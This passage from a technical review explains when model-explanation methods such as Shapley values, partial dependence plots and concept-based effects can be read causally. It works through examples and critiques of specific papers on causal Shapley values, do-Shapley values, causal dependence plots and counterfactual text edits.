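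- **A feature connected to the outcome by an inducing path.** On such a path, every observed variable between the two ends is a collider and also a cause of the outcome. This happens in the vaccination example if fever itself raises the risk of death. (A looser version of the path can have the same result.)

In the vaccination and sore-arm cases, the feature is independent of the outcome when we don't condition on fever, so we can use a simple independence test to remove the feature. This doesn't work when there is an inducing path, because vaccination then affects death through fever.

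Cheng and colleagues tested the theorems on random graphs with 40, 60 or 80 variables, using logistic regression and random forests trained on 10,000 cases per data set. When no variables were hidden, the agreement between direct causes and features with a nonzero response was 98% to 99% for logistic regression on the sparsest graphs, and as low as 93% on denser ones. When two to six variables were hidden but had observed proxies or causes, agreement ranged from 83.6% to 99%. Inducing paths were uncommon, with 2 to 10 cases per hundred random graphs.

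These figures support less than the paper concludes from them. Cheng and colleagues define their measure as the union of the two sets divided by the number of true causes, which could never be less than 100%. They presumably meant the intersection, which would make the measure the share of direct causes that the method found. False positives don't affect that share, so the experiments don't test whether features with a nonzero response are really causes. For the same reason, false positives can't explain why the figures are lower with hidden variables, though the paper suggests they do.

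Results were worse when some direct causes were hidden and had no observed proxies or causes. With logistic regression and 40 variables, the share of direct causes found fell from 82.9% with two such hidden causes to 70.4% with six, and the model's accuracy fell from 78.9% to 65.0%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the method does not apply here. In theory, that seems too strict, since a hidden cause that is unrelated to every feature acts like ordinary noise. But noise makes it harder to learn P(Y | X), and the theorem requires the model to learn it exactly.

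A simulated car insurance data set shows how hard that requirement is to meet. The direct causes of a claim's cost were damage to the car, the car's value and theft. Logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost with 98.6% accuracy. The logistic regression's six largest average responses were all to damage or theft, but in the random forest, responses to the severity of the accident, which was not a direct cause, ranked fourth and fifth. Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts could use such differences to choose between equally accurate models. This works only if the experts already know the direct causes, so it can be used to check a model but not to discover causes.

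### A cause with an average response of zero

The theorem also implies that a feature with an average response of zero is not a direct cause. A small example disproves this. Let s1 be +1 if a patient takes a drug and −1 otherwise, and let s2 be +1 or −1 depending on a gene that affects both who takes the drug and how it works. Half the patients have each value of s1, and half have each value of s2. The chance of recovery is

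P(Y = 1) = 0.5 + 0.3·s1·s2 + 0.1·s2

| | s2 = +1 | s2 = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the drug (s1 = +1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Does not (s1 = −1) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Change due to the drug | +0.6 | −0.6 |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 60 percentage points in patients with one version of the gene and lowers it by 60 points in patients with the other, so it is a direct cause of recovery. But half the patients have each version, so the average response is zero.

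The example satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions. Suppose s1 and s2 have the same sign in 80% of patients. Then 74% of those who take the drug recover, compared with 62% of those who don't, so the drug and recovery are associated, as faithfulness requires. If s1 and s2 were independent, or if the formula had no 0.1·s2 term, this association would disappear, and a defender of the theorem could argue that the data were not faithful to the graph.

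The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Cheng and colleagues correctly argue that a direct cause and the outcome remain dependent once we know all the other features, so the model's response is nonzero in some cases. They then conclude that the average response must also be nonzero, but positive and negative responses can cancel. Their theorem about hidden variables relies on the same step.

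Averaging the absolute size of the response, or checking the ICE curves, would reveal opposite effects that cancel in the ordinary average. Exact cancellation is rare in real data, but partial cancellation can also hide a cause. A fitted model gives almost every feature a slightly nonzero average response, so an analyst needs some threshold for ignoring small values, and the average for a cause that helps some people and harms others may fall below it.

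### Features that come after the outcome

Medical models often break the assumption that no feature is a descendant of the outcome, because symptoms and test results are consequences of disease. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Let Y be 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and let C be the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast. The measured glucose is

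G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who has it. But given a glucose reading of 133, the chance of diabetes is about 50% if carbohydrate intake (C) is 60 and only about 2% if it is 85, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. The Shapley values for carbohydrate are therefore negative when intake is high, and a careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

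Statisticians call a feature like breakfast a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a simpler example. Suppose x1 is a signal plus a disturbance, and x2 is the disturbance alone. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal perfectly and gives both inputs weights of equal size, although x2 contains no information about the signal.

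Martin and Haufe also simulated patients whose body mass index (BMI) raised their risk of diabetes. When the features included two blood sugar measurements, the Shapley values suggested that a high BMI lowers the risk. Their proposed correction measures how informative each feature is while intervening on the other features instead of conditioning on them. Intervening on the glucose reading removes the arrows into it, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The correction requires a causal graph, and its scores still do not measure causal effects, since glucose, a consequence of diabetes, keeps a positive score.

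### One adjustment set per feature

Even if a model is perfect and all its features precede the outcome, its partial dependence curves usually can't give the total effect of every feature, because each curve adjusts for all the other features. If smoking affects a person's HIV risk and both are features, the curve for HIV correctly adjusts for smoking, but the curve for smoking also adjusts for HIV, a descendant of smoking. Estimating the effect of HIV requires including smoking in the model, while estimating the total effect of smoking requires leaving HIV out, so no single set of features makes both curves correct.

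In epidemiology, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named this problem the Table 2 fallacy, after the table in which medical papers usually list all the coefficients of one model. In their example, a study of how HIV infection affects the risk of stroke adjusts for smoking and age. Age affects smoking, both affect HIV, and all three affect stroke. They then add an unmeasured variable U that affects smoking and stroke.

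| Feature | Coefficient without U | Coefficient with U | Adjustment set for the total effect, with U |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Total effect | Total effect | Smoking and age |
| Smoking | Direct effect, not through HIV | Confounded by U | Age and U |
| Age | Direct effect, not through smoking or HIV | Biased, because smoking is a collider | None needed |

The coefficient for HIV is correct in both cases, which may lead readers to trust the other two. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy* advises fitting a separate model for each effect and concludes that analysts can usually interpret at most one coefficient per model as a total effect. One exception is an experiment that assigns several treatments independently at random. None of the treatments affects another, so one model can give the total effects of all of them. *Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on regression for prognosis and intervention,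 calls the circumstances in which one model can give several total effects "extremely restrictive".

The Boston random forest has the same limitation. If Zhao and Hastie's assumptions are right, its curve for pollution shows a total effect. But distance from the employment centres probably affects crime, pollution and other features of the model, so the model's curves for distance show at best a direct effect. The total and direct effects of distance have opposite signs. House prices are generally higher further out, but when the other features are held fixed, the model's predicted prices fall with distance, and most of the fall is very close to the centres.

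### How researchers misread attribution scores

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that business researchers increasingly use explanations of models to draw conclusions about the data. Sarpong and Commey list causal claims from published applied papers. One is that a feature with a higher score is more important "for the underlying phenomenon". Another is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. The second claim is wrong even as a description of the model. On a 90-degree day, temperature has a marginal Shapley value of +1 in the police model, but one more degree raises the forecast by only 0.05.

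Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), in *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, report that the older mistake with regression tables is still widespread, and cite a review that found it common in oral health research. They accept that listing many adjusted associations can be useful when a disease is new, as COVID-19 was, but want authors to avoid phrases such as "protective factor", which doctors may take as treatment advice.

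Some papers now explicitly warn against causal interpretations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* tells clinical researchers not to use partial dependence plots when they need causal answers. This is a sensible default, although Zhao and Hastie's result shows that it has exceptions. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a high SHAP score for embryo quality is not evidence that improving embryo quality would change the chance of a birth. It cites residual confounding and predictors that are correlated and jointly determined.

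## Should an effect that passes through other features be counted?

Suppose a model computes f = 2·X1 + 3·X2, and in the data X2 is 0.5 higher on average for each extra unit of X1. Adding one unit to the X1 input alone raises the output by 2. If we instead raise the real-world feature by one unit and X1 causes X2, then X2 also rises, and the output increases by 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. If a common cause explains the association, changing the real X1 doesn't affect X2, and the output rises by 2. The conditional expectation of the output given X1 rises by 3.5 in both cases, because it depends only on which values of X1 and X2 occur together.

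X1 has a direct effect of 2 on the model output and an indirect effect of 1.5 through X2, for a total effect of 3.5. Marginal Shapley values and partial dependence plots count only direct effects. Several groups of researchers want explanations to count indirect effects too, which requires a causal graph of the features.

This graph can leave out the real outcome Y, because an unmeasured common cause of a feature and Y does not confound that feature's effect on the model output Ŷ. Common causes of two features still matter. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* has an example in which a model predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Age affects education, and education affects seniority. Age is therefore a confounder for the effect of education, and seniority is a mediator. The backdoor criterion tells us to adjust for age alone:

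E[Ŷ | do(education = e)] = Σa E[Ŷ | e, a] P(a)

Marginal averaging also adjusts for seniority, so it leaves out any effect a degree has through promotion. Conditional averaging has the opposite problem, because it treats age as something a degree can change.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, kept the Shapley formula but changed the value of each set of features to

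v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The intervention here acts on the real-world features, so anything they cause can respond. In the opening example, let both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and take a case where both equal 1. The output is 5 and the average output is 0. If X1 causes X2, setting X1 alone gives 3.5, setting X2 alone gives 3, and setting both gives 5. The causal Shapley values are

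φ_1 = ½(3.5 − 0) + ½(5 − 3) = 2.75

φ_2 = ½(3 − 0) + ½(5 − 3.5) = 2.25

X1 gets credit for all of its direct effect but only half of its indirect effect, because in half the orders X2 has already been set and X1 can no longer change it.

Heskes and colleagues separate the direct and indirect parts of a feature's effect within each order in which the features are set. The direct part is the change in the expected output when the feature takes its actual value and the features not yet set keep their old distribution. The indirect part is the further change when the distribution of those features shifts in response. Averaged over the orders, the direct part for X1 is 2 and the indirect part is 0.75.

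Heskes and colleagues tried causal Shapley values on a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington from the season, the weather and the long-term trend. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals, which is low for October and high for December. Marginal Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, attributing the predictions mostly to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of the predictions to the season, so the explanations for the two days differed. Heskes and colleagues argue from psychological research that this is closer to how people explain events, since 13 degrees is warm for December and cool for October. They did not test this on users of the model, and they call for studies that do.

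An analyst rarely knows the whole graph, so the method accepts a partial order of groups. In the bicycle example, the trend comes first, then the season, then all the weather variables. For each group, the analyst must also say why its members are associated. Setting one member doesn't change the others if they share a hidden cause, but if they affect one another, it changes them just as conditioning on it would. The data can't show which explanation is right, because both can fit the same distribution.

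### Giving the credit to the earliest cause

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye et al., 2019) had already proposed a different way to use causal knowledge. An asymmetric Shapley value averages only over the feature orders in which causes come before their effects, rather than over every order. This gives up the symmetry axiom, but the values still add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) points out that partial causal knowledge is enough. An analyst who knows of only one cause can put it first and average over all orders of the rest.

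Frye and colleagues combined these restricted orders with conditional averaging. In the opening example, the methods divide the output of 5 between X1 and X2 as follows:

| Shapley value | If X1 causes X2 | If a common cause explains the association |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Conditional | 2.25 and 2.75 | 2.25 and 2.75 |
| Causal | 2.75 and 2.25 | 2 and 3 |
| Asymmetric, with conditional averaging | 3.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 and 2.75 |

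When X1 causes X2, the asymmetric value gives X1 its total effect. When the two features share a common cause, neither comes first, so the method falls back on the ordinary conditional values. Heskes and colleagues object that the method then credits one feature with an influence on the other that doesn't exist. They show that combining restricted orders with interventions instead of conditioning removes this error.

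A second problem remains even then, because asymmetric Shapley values can change when the analyst adds an arrow that has no effect. Suppose a model has two independent binary inputs, X1 and X2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each input gets a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst then adds an arrow from X1 to X2 with a strength of zero, the data and the model stay the same, but the asymmetric values become 0 for X1 and 1/2 for X2. The causal Shapley values do not change.

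Asymmetric values can also hide which input a model uses, so they don't suit an auditor who wants to know that. The three police models are temperature/10, temperature/20 + sales/80 and sales/40. If temperature comes first, then on a hot day it gets +2 and sales get 0 in all three cases, even though the third model doesn't use temperature. Causal Shapley values give sales 0, +0.5 and +1 respectively. Heskes and colleagues see a case for asymmetric values when events have a clear order in time, because people often blame the first cause in a sequence.

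### do-Shapley values and hidden confounders

*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) derives Shapley values with the same v(S) from a list of axioms and calls them do-Shapley values. They require a full causal graph, which may include unmeasured confounders as long as every v(S) is identifiable.

The smoking example satisfies this requirement, although nobody measured the genotype. In the invented study, 52.5% of people have cancer. The rate would be 54.75% if everyone smoked and 55% if everyone had tar, and setting both has the same effect as setting tar alone. For a smoker with tar, the do-Shapley values are therefore

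smoking: ½(54.75 − 52.5) + ½(55 − 55) = 1.125 percentage points

tar: ½(55 − 52.5) + ½(55 − 54.75) = 1.375 percentage points

With n features there are 2^n sets of features, and each may need its own formula and fitted models. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* proposes training one structural causal model on the data, using the known graph, and then simulating every intervention in it. If an effect is identifiable, the trained equations need not match the real ones, because any two models with the same graph and the same distribution of observed variables must give the same value for that effect.

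Many of the simulations are also redundant. In a chain A → B → Y, setting A has no effect on Y once we have set B. The same work gives an algorithm that finds such cases. In random graphs with up to 20 features and one in ten of the possible arrows present, it avoided about 90% of the evaluations. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orders, it cut the time to explain one case from about 26 minutes to 21.

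In *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) group all the sets of features that must have the same value and evaluate each group once. With n features, the number of groups ranges from roughly n to 2^n, depending on the graph. On 156 data sets, it was often far below 2^n. Once their method had evaluated every group, only rounding error remained, while standard estimators still had visible errors after twice as many evaluations. Witter and colleagues also proved that do-Shapley values are identifiable if and only if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable. An analyst can therefore check identifiability before starting, using one check for each of the n features.

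These savings mostly disappear when explaining a model that uses all its features. Every input then has its own arrow into Ŷ, so no input fully blocks another's effect, and all 2^n sets are different. The savings apply to real outcomes, or to models with a few inputs and many features further upstream. The experiments also provide little evidence of causal accuracy, because Witter and colleagues learned the graphs from the data and then treated them as true.

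### Causal dependence plots

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, do for curves what causal Shapley values do for single predictions. In their main example, a model predicts graduates' starting salary S from parental income P and school funding F, and the data come from

F = 2P³ + U_F

S = F − P² + U_S

P varies between 0 and 1.5, and the U's are small random disturbances. Income raises salary by raising funding, but its direct effect on salary is negative.

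A total dependence plot shows how the model's output changes when parents' income (P) changes and school funding (F) responds. For each row of data, the analyst first calculates the disturbance, which is the difference between actual funding and the funding that income predicts. A school with P = 0.5 and F = 0.35 has a disturbance of 0.10, because its predicted funding is 0.25. If P is set to 1, predicted funding rises to 2.00, and adding the same disturbance gives 2.10. The analyst runs the model with P = 1 and F = 2.10, repeats this for other incomes and other rows, and averages the resulting curves.

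Suppose the model has learned the salary equation exactly. For this school, the curve that lets funding change rises from 0.10 to 1.10. An ordinary individual curve, which keeps funding at 0.35, falls from 0.10 to −0.65. Both curves describe the model correctly.

Loftus and colleagues also define a natural direct dependence plot, which changes the chosen feature and then resets everything downstream of it to its observed value. They prove that, for any causal graph of the features, this plot is identical to a partial dependence plot with its individual curves. Resetting the descendants undoes the change's effects on other features, so the model receives the original row with one value replaced, as it does in a partial dependence plot. Every partial dependence plot therefore has a causal meaning, but only as a direct effect on Ŷ. It supports conclusions about Y only if the conditions in the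 previous section also hold.

The plots can also mislead about the world when the model is wrong. A random forest trained on the salary data showed an increasing direct effect of income, although the true direct effect decreases. In a linear model, the total dependence on income was still curved, because funding depends nonlinearly on income.

A neural network predicted the level of one protein, p44/42, from real measurements of other proteins in human cells. The prediction rose with the protein PKA when the proteins downstream of PKA could respond, and fell when they were held fixed. The partial dependence plot and SHAP both showed only the fall. A biologist using either one to judge how an experiment that raised PKA would change the prediction would have got the direction wrong.

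The analyst needs to model only the chosen feature and whatever it affects. The method can also show how the output depends on a variable that is not an input, if the graph connects it to the inputs. An auditor could use this to study how a lender's model responds to an attribute that the lender left out.

### Building the links into the network

In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) build the feature graph into the model. In one example, a network predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. They argue that status should have no direct effect on the prediction but may have an indirect one through education and job role. An ordinary network can't separate the direct effect from the indirect one because its inputs are not connected to one another.

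Their network has extra connections between inputs that follow the arrows of the causal graph. Each round of training has two phases:

- In the first, the links stay fixed and the rest of the network learns from the recorded features.
- In the second, the links compute each feature that has parents in the graph, and the network makes its prediction from the computed values. All the weights then change to reduce the prediction error plus a penalty for computed features that differ from the recorded ones.

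The method assumes that every confounder is measured. It finds a feature's total effect by comparing the output when the feature is set to x with the output when it is set to a baseline x*. For the direct effect, it makes the same comparison but holds the feature's children at their baseline values. For the indirect effect, it holds the feature at x* and gives its children the values they would have under x. In the opening example, with a change from 0 to 1, the total effect is 3.5, the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is 1.5.

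Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as the sum of the direct and indirect effects, but this fails when features interact. Let f = X1·X2, let X2 always equal X1, and change X1 from 0 to 1. The total effect is 1, but the direct effect is 1 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the indirect effect is 0 × 1 − 0 = 0. Heskes and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the indirect effect after the feature has taken its new value. When X1 is set first, their split gives a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of 1, which add up to the total.

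Reddy and colleagues also claim that causal Shapley values differ from the effects given by backdoor adjustment. The opening example confirms this, since X1 has a causal Shapley value of 2.75 and a total effect of 3.5. They explain that a Shapley value also includes cases where other features have already been set. But the total effect is still part of the calculation, as the step from setting no features to setting X1 alone.

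The difference is not a defect of Shapley values either, because a method that divides up a prediction can't give every feature its total effect. When both features equal 1, the total effects are 3.5 for X1 and 3 for X2. These add up to 6.5, but the output is 5, because the 1.5 that passes from X1 through X2 is counted twice.

For this reason, experiments that score causal Shapley values by their distance from total effects favour other methods from the start. Reddy and colleagues ran such experiments, and report these average errors for total effects:

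| Data | Reddy and colleagues' method | Causal Shapley values | Chattopadhyay and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Car fuel economy | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Lung cancer | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Proteins | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |

The advantage nearly disappears for indirect effects, the paper's main subject. Reddy and colleagues could measure these only in the simulated data, where their method's average error was 1.67, against 1.72 for causal Shapley values. Causal Shapley values did slightly better on the other measure, which compares the shapes of the curves, with 2.80 against 2.86.

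In the simulation, a variable W affects the outcome only through two other features, so its total and indirect effects are the same. Yet the method's reported error for W is 0.04 for the total effect and 3.09 for the indirect effect. Different scales might explain this. So could the formula that Reddy and colleagues give for the true effects. As printed, it takes a marginal average over all the other inputs, including mediators, which would give W a true "total" effect of zero. They define valid adjustment sets correctly elsewhere, so the error may be only in the printed formula. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the table is weak evidence that the method recovers total effects.

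Another weakness of the car data is that the "true" effects are correct only if the graph is correct. Reddy and colleagues drew that graph themselves from domain knowledge and checked each arrow by asking GPT-3.5.

Training the links also produces a new network, so this method can't explain one that is already in use. The new networks were nearly as accurate on the lung cancer and protein data, but the error on the car data rose from 0.008 to 0.013. Loftus and colleagues avoid changing the network by keeping the causal model of the features separate from it.

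### Where the variation comes from

All these methods credit X2 with variation that it may only be passing on. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2024) separates what each variable adds from what it inherits. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to neural networks and explains it with a relay race. If runner A hands over the baton late, runner B will hand it over late too, but B's intrinsic contribution to the team's delay is only the time that B lost.

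To calculate it, we substitute the equations for the features into one another until only the independent disturbances remain. If X1 causes X2 in the opening example, then X1 = U1, X2 = 0.5·U1 + U2, and

f = 2·U1 + 3(0.5·U1 + U2) = 3.5·U1 + 3·U2

With both features standardised, U1 has a variance of 1 and U2 a variance of 0.75. The output's variance is therefore 12.25 + 6.75 = 19, and X1 contributes 64% of it. When disturbances interact, a feature's contribution depends on which others are already known, so the method averages over the possible orders. Saha and colleagues suggest using only orders in which causes come before their effects. If there are no hidden confounders, the contributions can then be computed from the observed features without recovering the disturbances.

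Intrinsic contributions help find where differences between predictions originate, for example whether a treatment adds to predicted recovery time or mostly reflects how ill the patients were beforehand. They don't predict the result of an intervention, because raising X2 by one unit raises the output by 3 wherever X2's usual variation comes from.

### The program alone, or the program and its world

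Heskes and colleagues agree with Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum that setting a program's inputs leads to marginal averaging, but they choose not to separate inputs from real-world features because they want root causes to get credit. Janzing's graph can represent both positions, since we can intervene on the input to get the direct effect or on the real-world feature to get the total effect.

The choice therefore depends on what someone might change. An engineer asking how a corrupted field would affect the output needs the direct effect, as does a lender worried that applicants will misreport one number. An employee asking how a degree would change their predicted salary needs the total effect, since a degree may lead to seniority. An auditor may need both, because a model's output can depend on the consequences of a protected attribute without depending directly on the attribute. Whether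 those consequences are unfair is a separate judgement that may differ from one path to another.

Total effects also involve fewer unnatural inputs. If we set the real temperature to 90 degrees, ice cream sales rise with it, so the police model's input never combines a hot day with low sales. But if we set sales high on a cool day, the input is still unnatural, because sales don't affect the weather.

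The disadvantage of total effects is that they require knowing how the features affect one another, and they can be badly wrong if the assumed graph is wrong. Direct effects on the model output don't require this knowledge. In the opening example, let b be the part of the 0.5 association that comes from X1 causing X2. The total effect is 2 + 3b, which ranges from 2 to 3.5 as b goes from 0 to 0.5, and the same data fit every value in that range. In the salary example, even the sign of the effect depends on the graph. Raising parental income from 0.5 to 1 raises the predicted salary by 1 if income affects funding, and lowers it by 0.75 if it doesn't.

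Even with a correct graph, the equations that connect the features have to be estimated, and an error in one can spread to every feature downstream. Some formula-based estimators stay accurate when one of their fitted models is wrong, but *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* acknowledges that its single-model approach lacks this protection.

Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the curve under each graph the analyst considers plausible and showing the range. They did this for the salary example with and without the arrow from income to funding. The range is not a confidence interval, and it can't account for graphs nobody considered. Reporting the direct and indirect effects separately also helps, because a reader who rejects the graph can still use the direct effect.

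## What goes wrong when explanations use concepts instead of raw inputs?

The police model has two inputs, and a person can understand both. An image classifier may have over a hundred thousand, each the brightness of one color in one pixel, and changing any one usually doesn't change the prediction. People prefer explanations that use concepts, which are human-readable properties such as wing shape or the sentiment of a review. Highlighting important pixels is a poor substitute. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) ran SHAP on a bird classifier, and it highlighted patches of the bird. The highlighting could not show whether wing shape or wing pattern mattered, because both occupy the same patch.

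But a concept is not a model input, so there is no field in which to type a new value for it. Sani and colleagues' graph has four layers:

Y → Z → X → Ŷ

Y is the true label, such as the bird's species. It affects the concepts Z, which may also affect one another. The camera turns the concepts into pixels X, and the model computes its output Ŷ from the pixels alone. For a language model, X is the text.

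This brings confounding back. When an analyst sets some of a model's inputs, the remaining inputs block every backdoor path, because the program's list of inputs is complete. Nobody has a complete list of concepts. Suppose a classifier answers "water bird" whenever it detects water in the background, and that 90% of photos of birds with webbed feet show water, compared with 10% of other photos. An analyst who has labels for feet but not for backgrounds will find an 80-point difference in the output, although the feet have no effect on it. The open path is

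feet ← Y → background → X → Ŷ

Adjusting for species would block this path, but all birds of one species have the same kind of feet, so positivity fails. This adjustment would also not be enough if an unlisted concept directly affected a listed one.

### A concept left off the list

Sani and colleagues show what an omission can do to a Shapley value. In their example, three concepts share the cause Y, Z2 and Z3 also affect Z1, and the output is

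Ŷ = a·Z1·Z3 + b·Z1 + c·Z2

If all three concepts are on the list, adjusting for Z2 and Z3 gives Z1 the value

φ_1 = ½a(z1·E[Z3] − E[Z1·Z3] + z1·z3 − z3·E[Z1]) + b(z1 − E[Z1])

For an image in which Z1 has its average value, this reduces to −½a·Cov(Z1, Z3), which is not zero if Z1 and Z3 are correlated. If the analyst leaves out Z3, the formula becomes

φ_1 = (z1 − E[Z1])(a·z3 + b)

For the same image this is zero, so a concept that affects the output gets no credit.

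The algebra is right, but the zero depends on keeping Z3 at its actual value while averaging over the other concepts. An analyst without labels for Z3 would more likely estimate the average output for each combination of Z1 and Z2, which lets Z3 vary with them. Let a = 1 and b = c = 0, let Z1 and Z3 be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.6, and let Z2 be unrelated to both. For an image with z1 = 0, the correct value is −0.3. Keeping Z3 fixed gives 0, while letting it vary with Z1 gives −0.6, because Z1 then also gets Z3's share. Leaving out a concept can therefore hide or exaggerate the importance of another.

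### Learning a graph that allows for hidden concepts

Sani and colleagues don't assume that the list is complete. They use an algorithm called FCI, which learns a graph from data and allows for hidden common causes. It needs only the concept labels and the model's outputs for a set of images, so an outside auditor can use it without access to the model. FCI starts with an edge between every two variables and deletes an edge if the two are independent given some set of the others. It then uses the pattern of independences to work out directions. An edge between a concept and the output can mean one of three things:

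- **Z → Ŷ:** the concept affects the output, perhaps through other concepts.
- **Z ↔ Ŷ:** the concept doesn't affect the output, but a hidden variable affects both.
- **Z ∘→ Ŷ:** the concept may affect the output, but a hidden common cause could also explain the association.

One test of the method used simulated images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. Horizontal bars and circles each make triangles more likely. A neural network detects the shapes, and a logistic regression predicts the label from them. The regression gives triangles a small weight (0.074, against 1.56 for horizontal bars), but this never changes the predicted label, which is positive exactly when both kinds of bar are present.

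Sani and colleagues then left horizontal bars off the list of concepts. The simulation's equations imply that about 62% of images with a triangle get a positive label, compared with 22% of those without. Adjusting for vertical bars shrinks the difference to 13 points, but the triangle's true effect is zero. FCI correctly found that a hidden variable links triangles to the output and that vertical bars are a possible cause.

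FCI could rule out triangles as a cause only because the circles were labelled. Circles affect triangles but are independent of the output. If triangles affected the output, circles would be associated with it too, so the link between triangles and the output must come from something else. The method therefore needs a variable like this for each doubtful concept. It also assumes that the data are faithful to the graph, an assumption also used in Cheng and colleagues' theorem.

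Sani and colleagues studied a network that sorted real bird photographs into nine groups with 87% accuracy. They merged the data set's 312 yes-or-no attributes into 26 concepts, partly because many combinations of the original attributes rarely or never occur. They then ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape were the most stable causes or possible causes of the network's predictions, while wing colour was not a stable one.

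A second network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 75% accuracy. Among the possible causes of its output, the most stable were infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). Sani and colleagues call this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia. However, they chose the 120 comparison images because the radiologists' reports listed no findings, so none of the seven concepts appears in any of them. This selection makes every finding correlate with pneumonia in the data, whatever the network detects. FCI can allow for selection in principle, but Sani and colleagues set that possibility aside.

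Even when the method identifies a cause, it doesn't measure the size of the effect. It also works poorly when some concepts completely determine others. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that the data may fail to identify any cause, in which case an auditor learns only that the list of concepts or the background assumptions are insufficient.

### The causal concept effect

To measure size, researchers use the causal concept effect. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, define it for a change in a concept C from c to c′ as

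E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

The intervention acts on the process that produces the text or image, so it can also change any concepts that C affects, which makes the measured effect a total effect. An individual version compares the model's output for one text with its output for the text that the same process would have produced if C had been different and all outside influences had stayed the same. Nobody observes that second text, but there are three main ways to estimate the effect without it.

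### Adjusting for labelled concepts

If the labelled concepts include a valid adjustment set, the backdoor formula applies with the model output as the outcome. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) uses it to describe how a mathematical concept affects a language model's success at solving problems. Hard problems make it less likely both that the model uses the concept and that it answers correctly. In a simple regression, this adds a bias of

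Cov(use, difficulty) / Var(use) × the change in success per unit of difficulty

Both the covariance and the change in success are negative, so the bias is positive and the concept looks more helpful than it is. Adjusting for difficulty removes the bias if difficulty is the only confounder.

Analysts often adjust by matching. For each text, they find similar texts in which the concept has the other value and compare the model's outputs. This uses only natural texts, but it can't adjust for unlabelled concepts unless the similarity measure happens to capture them. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) also requires a reliable causal graph of the concepts and assumes that the graph is Markovian, meaning that the concepts have no hidden common causes. Sani and colleagues wanted to avoid this assumption.

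### Editing one concept in the input

The second way is to change the concept in the text or image and run the model again. The analyst now decides the concept's value, so its usual causes no longer affect it. Sani and colleagues describe a Google image-labelling tool that labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When users recoloured the hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular". *OCCAM* (2026) automates such tests for image classifiers by removing one concept at a time and recording how the scores change. It proposes concepts separately for each image, so nobody has to list them in advance.

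Editing a text to change one concept used to be difficult. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) avoided it by retraining a language model so that its internal representation of a text no longer contained the concept, then comparing predictions with and without the concept. Language models can now do the editing. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) uses a causal graph to write instructions to change the target concept and keep its confounders fixed. For a total effect, the instructions do not require the mediators to stay fixed.

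An edit also changes the wording, which can itself change a model's answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When one sentence was paraphrased instead and the gender left alone, the model changed its answer to 14.1%. An auditor who ran only the gender test could have reported a gender bias when most of the changes were due to the wording.

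In causal terms, "change the gender" covers several treatments, because an editor can make the change in many ways and each may have a different effect. Yang and colleagues therefore test whether an edit changes the output more than a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the words. When they applied this test to an earlier study that had reported that medical models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style, only 5 of 120 comparisons were statistically significant. The test can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias in models that guess people's occupations from short biographies.

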